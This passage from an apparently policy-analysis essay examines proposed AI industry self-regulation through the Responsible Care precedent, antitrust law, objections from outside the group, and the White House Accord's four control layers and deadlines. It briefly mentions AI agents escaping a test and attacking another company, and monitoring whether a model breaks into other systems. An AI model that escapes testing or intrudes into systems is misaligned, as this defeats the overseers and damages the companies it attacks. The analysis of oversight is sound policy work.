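Musk has proposed that competing AI companies test one another's models before release. The testers would know where to look for problems, but this would be harder than having power companies inspect one another's nuclear plants. In the 1980s most US power companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could learn a Pennsylvania plant's methods without threatening its business. An OpenAI engineer who examined Google's next model would learn things that could help OpenAI compete. Certified outside auditors avoid some of this problem, as long as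 they don't also work for a rival developer.

The companies' plan includes no known counterpart to the mutual insurer or the Commission. An insurer might be easier to add than a commission, since companies could arrange it without a new law. The price of cover could, for example, depend on whether a developer had fixed the faults its auditor found.

### Responsible Care and self-regulation without sanctions

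The chemical industry provides evidence of what can happen without either. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and accident safety. From 1989 members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years they reported their own progress, and the association expelled no one for failing to comply.

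King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied whether membership led companies to pollute less. They followed about 3,600 facilities, owned by roughly 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took each facility's toxic emissions from a federal register, weighted them by how dangerous the chemicals were, and compared the total with the typical total for a facility of that size in the same industry.

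King and Lenox found that companies with relatively high pollution were more likely to join the programme. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. A member could benefit from the programme's reputation while other companies reduced their pollution. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

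Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. Their result was even worse, with membership estimated to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

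But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. This result is a serious objection to the view that voluntary codes never work.

One plausible explanation is that an accident can kill a company's own employees, destroy its equipment and stop production, so a manager has good reason to use any advice that helps prevent one. Ordinary pollution mostly harms people outside the company and is easier to overlook.

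If that is right, the Authority's voluntary standards might work reasonably well for dangers that embarrass or harm the developer, such as agents that escape a test and attack another company. They would probably work less well where a shortcut saves the developer time and outsiders bear the risk. For example, if a developer rushes a biology test, the model might be on sale for months before anybody misuses it, and investigators might never connect the harm to the test.

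In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems under Responsible Care. The AI companies intend to certify auditors from the start, which makes their plan stronger in that respect than the programme King and Lenox studied. But somebody would still have to act on any breach the auditors found.

### What antitrust law is likely to allow

The three companies are competitors, so US antitrust law limits what they can agree to do together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually judge safety standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, and an agreement made with good intentions can still be illegal.

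In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that a private group can't decide that competition itself is too dangerous. An agreement between AI companies to stop racing each other could face the same legal objection.

In another case, steel companies recruited new members to a fire safety association to vote to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which competed with steel ones, out of its standard. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that the companies were not immune from an antitrust claim. A standards body is much safer legally if outsiders can take part, no single interest controls the vote and decisions rest on technical evidence.

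Applied to AI, these principles suggest roughly the following:

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish common methods for testing models | Low | Developers still compete, and buyers can compare products more easily |
| Share jailbreaks and security threats | Low | US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns |
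| Certify auditors | Low to moderate | Fair criteria and a right of appeal help, but developers must not shut out auditors they dislike |
| Agree not to supply developers that lack a certificate | High | It could amount to a boycott of competitors |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | High | Competitors would be jointly restricting what they offer |

A company can still delay its own model for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but promising a competitor that it will do so is dangerous.

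Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from new rivals.

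Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that would benefit from such rules are helping to write them. But it is mainly a reason to oppose a broad exemption. A waiver could cover only the exchange of test results and a short delay after a serious finding, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

Dropping federal oversight probably made the legal problem worse. Courts have given stock exchanges and other financial bodies some protection from antitrust claims when the SEC actively supervises the conduct. The Authority would have no such supervisor. A 2004 federal law reduces the damages that qualifying standards organisations can face, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

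The coordinated slowdown is therefore the part of Hassabis's proposal that could influence releases most and is least likely to survive without government help. If Congress ordered a delay, or authorised a supervised body to order one, companies could comply with much less risk.

### Objections from outside the group

Smaller developers could fairly describe the Authority as a cartel if its three founders wrote rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. A $5 million test is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a new company. The founders could also choose benchmarks that put a competitor in the frontier class just as it began to win their customers.

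Hassabis's proposal partly answered this objection by exempting start-ups and universities whose models were not at the frontier, and by giving independent experts a majority on the board. The founders could meet the objection by adopting both rules and charging fees according to revenue, but they have not yet done so.

Hassabis wanted the same tests for closed models and open models, whose weights are published. The safety case for this is strong because publishing weights is irreversible. But a standard that required developers to monitor every user, or to switch off a model after an incident, would effectively prohibit open release. Open-source representatives on the board could object to such a rule, but a few seats would not give them a veto.

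Some developers of open models reject the idea behind such limits. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to technology. His argument is reasonable for software flaws, because broad access lets more people find and repair them, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons, because defenders can't repair the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

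Meta has published open models and is not among the three companies behind the plan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued more generally that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. The accident figures from Responsible Care partly support this view, because they show that companies can improve when their failures harm them. But the pollution figures suggest that the incentive weakens when the harm falls on others.

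Foreign developers might not submit their models. The only reason Hassabis gave for them to do so was access to the US market, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. That could persuade a company with many American customers once the tests became compulsory. But denying market access would do little to stop people abroad from using an untested model, or Americans from downloading its weights. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

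On 4 December, King Charles III presented an international statement, the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch. Under the principles, developers and the companies that deploy AI should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National, the principles are not designed to shape a future regulatory system, so they do not prevent a developer that supports them from releasing a model.

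### The White House Accord

The US government has backed a different voluntary arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for advanced AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves".

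Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
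- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other layers and oversees repairs

This structure is sensible because, in principle, an auditor's finding would reach directors even if a product manager wanted to ignore it. Including training also matters, given the Hugging Face attack.

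But each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model until the board committee has read them. The companies did say it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

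On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some dates, CNA (2026) reported. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which is now part of it.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place |
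| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last date is less firm than the others because the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important, or whether the minimum standards require more than the company already did.

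The Accord has had some effect on how companies organise their safety work, since OpenAI presented its embedded evaluators partly as a way to meet the Accord's commitments. There is no evidence yet that the Accord has changed a release. It could gain some legal force under California's SB 53 if a developer copied its commitments into a safety framework.

The Authority could provide some of what the Accord lacks, particularly a common standard for auditors. The Accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and three of them are the companies planning the Authority. But the signatories are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December, possibly before the Authority opens. If Google or OpenAI were already using an auditor, the Authority's decision on whether to certify that auditor would be an early test of its independence from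 its founders.
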